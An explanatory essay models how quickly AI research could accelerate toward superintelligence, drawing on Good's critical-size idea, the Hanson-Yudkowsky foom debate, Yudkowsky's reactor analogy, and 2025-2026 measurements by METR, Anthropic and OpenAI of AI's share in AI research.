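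A machine that can do AI research need not be a human-level AI. Suppose someone thinks ordinary progress will take thirty years to reach human-level AI, because robots are clumsy and models learn poorly on the job. If a machine could take over AI research in five years, and its successors needed another five to fix those weaknesses and surpass humans, superintelligence would arrive in ten years. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence soon and still agree with sceptics about how much today's machines lack.

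### A simple model of the last step

Let A be the machines' ability at AI research, counting that of the human researchers as 1. A simple model makes the growth of ability proportional to ability raised to a power k:

dA/dt = cA^k

The constant c sets the starting speed. The exponent k depends on whether greater ability outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvement. When ability doubles, it grows 2^k times as fast, but it also has twice as far to go before it doubles again. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^k times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

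| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ability after three years | Time to reach 1,024 times human ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 5 | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 8 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 68 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinite after two years | 2 years |

If k is below 1, ability would grow rapidly at first, but each doubling would take longer than the last. If k equals 1, ability would grow by a steady percentage each year, as computing power did under Moore's law, and no single year would look like an explosion. If k is above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last until a shortage of chips or some other resource slowed growth, since no real machine could follow the equation to infinity.

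These cases are hard to tell apart early on. After eighteen months, ability would be 2.6, 2.8, 3.2 or 4 times the human level for the four values of k in the table, and tests of AI are not precise enough to separate most of these.

The transition could be fast even with a low k. If the first doubling took a week instead of a year, machines with a k of 0.5 would reach 1,024 times human ability in 75 weeks. The length of the transition depends on both c and k, and Good estimated neither.

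### Hanson and Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

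Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

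Yudkowsky replied that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The distinction is fair because Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. But Hanson's point about small insights still applies if better AI depends on thousands of separate fixes that each need testing.

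They also disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. Hanson listed things that keep competitors close, including information leaks and shared standards. Anthropic now resembles UberTool in some ways, since it uses its best internal models to build later ones. It evidently worries about leaks too, because when METR assessed its research, Anthropic removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers".

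### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment, namely how much intelligence a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron can release others. His multiplier k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, not the exponent in the growth equation.

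In an "intelligence fizzle", the multiplier is below 1. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose gain is the logarithm of the work it puts in. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises it only to 3.0013, so self-improvement stops almost at once. Yudkowsky based this case on the many search problems in which each small gain needs far more computing power than the last.

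In an "intelligence combustion", the multiplier is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown this way for many decades, with people reinvesting what they discover, and machines might add to that growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. Even that growth would be startlingly fast, but no single machine would outgrow everyone else.

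In an "intelligence explosion", the multiplier is well above 1. Yudkowsky's main evidence for one was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that a machine could use its discoveries to enlarge or speed up its own brain, which people have never been able to do. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks because brains roughly tripled in size over that period, so it does not show how much a designer could gain without more hardware.

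The reactor also shows why the length of each round matters. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in 1942, the multiplier was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not come out late, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplier. A machine that has to wait for new chip factories is like Fermi's reactor, while one that can rewrite its own software is like a reactor with no late neutrons. Yudkowsky expected the software improvements to come first, but he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably cannot work out.

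Yudkowsky recommended a 2012 survey by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, as an overview. The survey lists obstacles and accelerators, mainly on the path to human-level AI. The obstacles include the end of Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society and a decision not to build such machines. The accelerators include cheaper hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets and the rush to be first. For the step beyond human-level AI, Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed to advantages software has over brains. For example, people can copy it, edit it and run it on more hardware. Copying matters most at the start, because a company that had one machine researcher could soon have thousands, though the copies and their experiments would need chips.

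### A model of faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. His starting point was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In his simplest model, a researcher's output then rises by

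8^0.5 = 2.83

The answer changes little if code can easily replace other work or hardly at all. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa borrowed a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With computing power unchanged, labour worth 2.83 times as much makes research 1.77 times as fast.

Kwa's weakest assumption is about the value of the code. If AI writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, a researcher's output only about doubles. People may also ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's best guess was 2.5 times the output per researcher, though he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

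Greenblatt's formula also shows how an explosion could fail. If machine labour doubles but computing power stays the same, research becomes only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. The doublings then get shorter only if each one takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the one before. In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation the limit was 2, because he left out experiments. If research did not get harder at all, the exponent k in the growth equation would be 1.55. Researchers disagree about how quickly it gets harder, so the formula alone is not enough to tell whether k is above 1. More chips would help. By Kwa's figures, computing power is tripling every year, which alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year.

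### AI doing AI research

In early 2025 there was little sign of any of this. In a trial by METR, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results were unreliable. Its researchers thought the tools were probably speeding developers up more by then. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast and overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

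That assessment found a much larger effect. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This rough estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

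Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work to produce these figures, and they may have overstated Claude's share. The percentages also do not measure how important the work was.

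Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But growth from 1% to 26% is a poor guide to growth from 90% to 100%, because the last tasks machines take over are likely to be the hardest for them.

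Choosing what to work on may be one of them. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic reported that Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps.

By August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would have about quadrupled the company's research labour. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and staff used the agents very little for high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take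 up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It also thinks computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease.

### From a doubled pace to a date

In November 2026 Cotra wrote that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The growth equation gives much the same answer. When k is above 1, the percentage growth rate of ability at any moment is

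1 / ((k − 1) × time left before infinity)

If the growth rate has doubled in the past year, the time left must have halved from two years to one, whatever the value of k. If the rate has risen r-fold in the past year, the time left is 1/(r − 1) years.

| Pace compared with a year earlier | Time left |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | 1 year |
| 2.9 times | About 6 months |

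METR's range therefore gives times from six months to ten years, even if the model is right. These times are approximate because METR compared periods longer than single years. They also depend on the assumption that each point on a scale of benchmark scores represents a fixed percentage gain in research ability, which nobody has shown to be true.

The larger problem is that one doubling of the pace need not lead to another. METR's researchers thought that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, and it found no acceleration on the fourth. Changing to a better kind of model can raise the pace once and then leave it steady, and so far that would look the same as the start of repeated doublings. A second doubling in 2027, without an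 equally large change in method or spending, would be much stronger evidence that k is above 1.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. That is evidence against the acceleration ending soon, but outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Uneven abilities and Good's critical size

Good expected a machine to be of little use until it neared a critical size, and then to surpass people almost at once. Instead, abilities have arrived unevenly. Models write most of Anthropic's code, but when Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee (listed in *Our latest work*). Machines have therefore been speeding up AI research for some time without replacing researchers.

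This weakens Good's picture of a sudden start, but a threshold could still appear in the speed of research. Suppose AI does part of the work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The work then takes only as long as the human part:

| Share of the work AI does | Output per researcher | Research speed with the same computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
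| 90% | 10 times | 3.5 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 12.6 times |

The last column uses Greenblatt's formula. When AI goes from doing none of the work to doing half, research becomes 1.5 times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% makes it more than three times as fast again. Research speeds up gradually while people still hold up the work, then abruptly once they no longer do. Someone who saw AI take over most research tasks with little effect on the pace could easily conclude, wrongly, that automating the rest would also have little effect.
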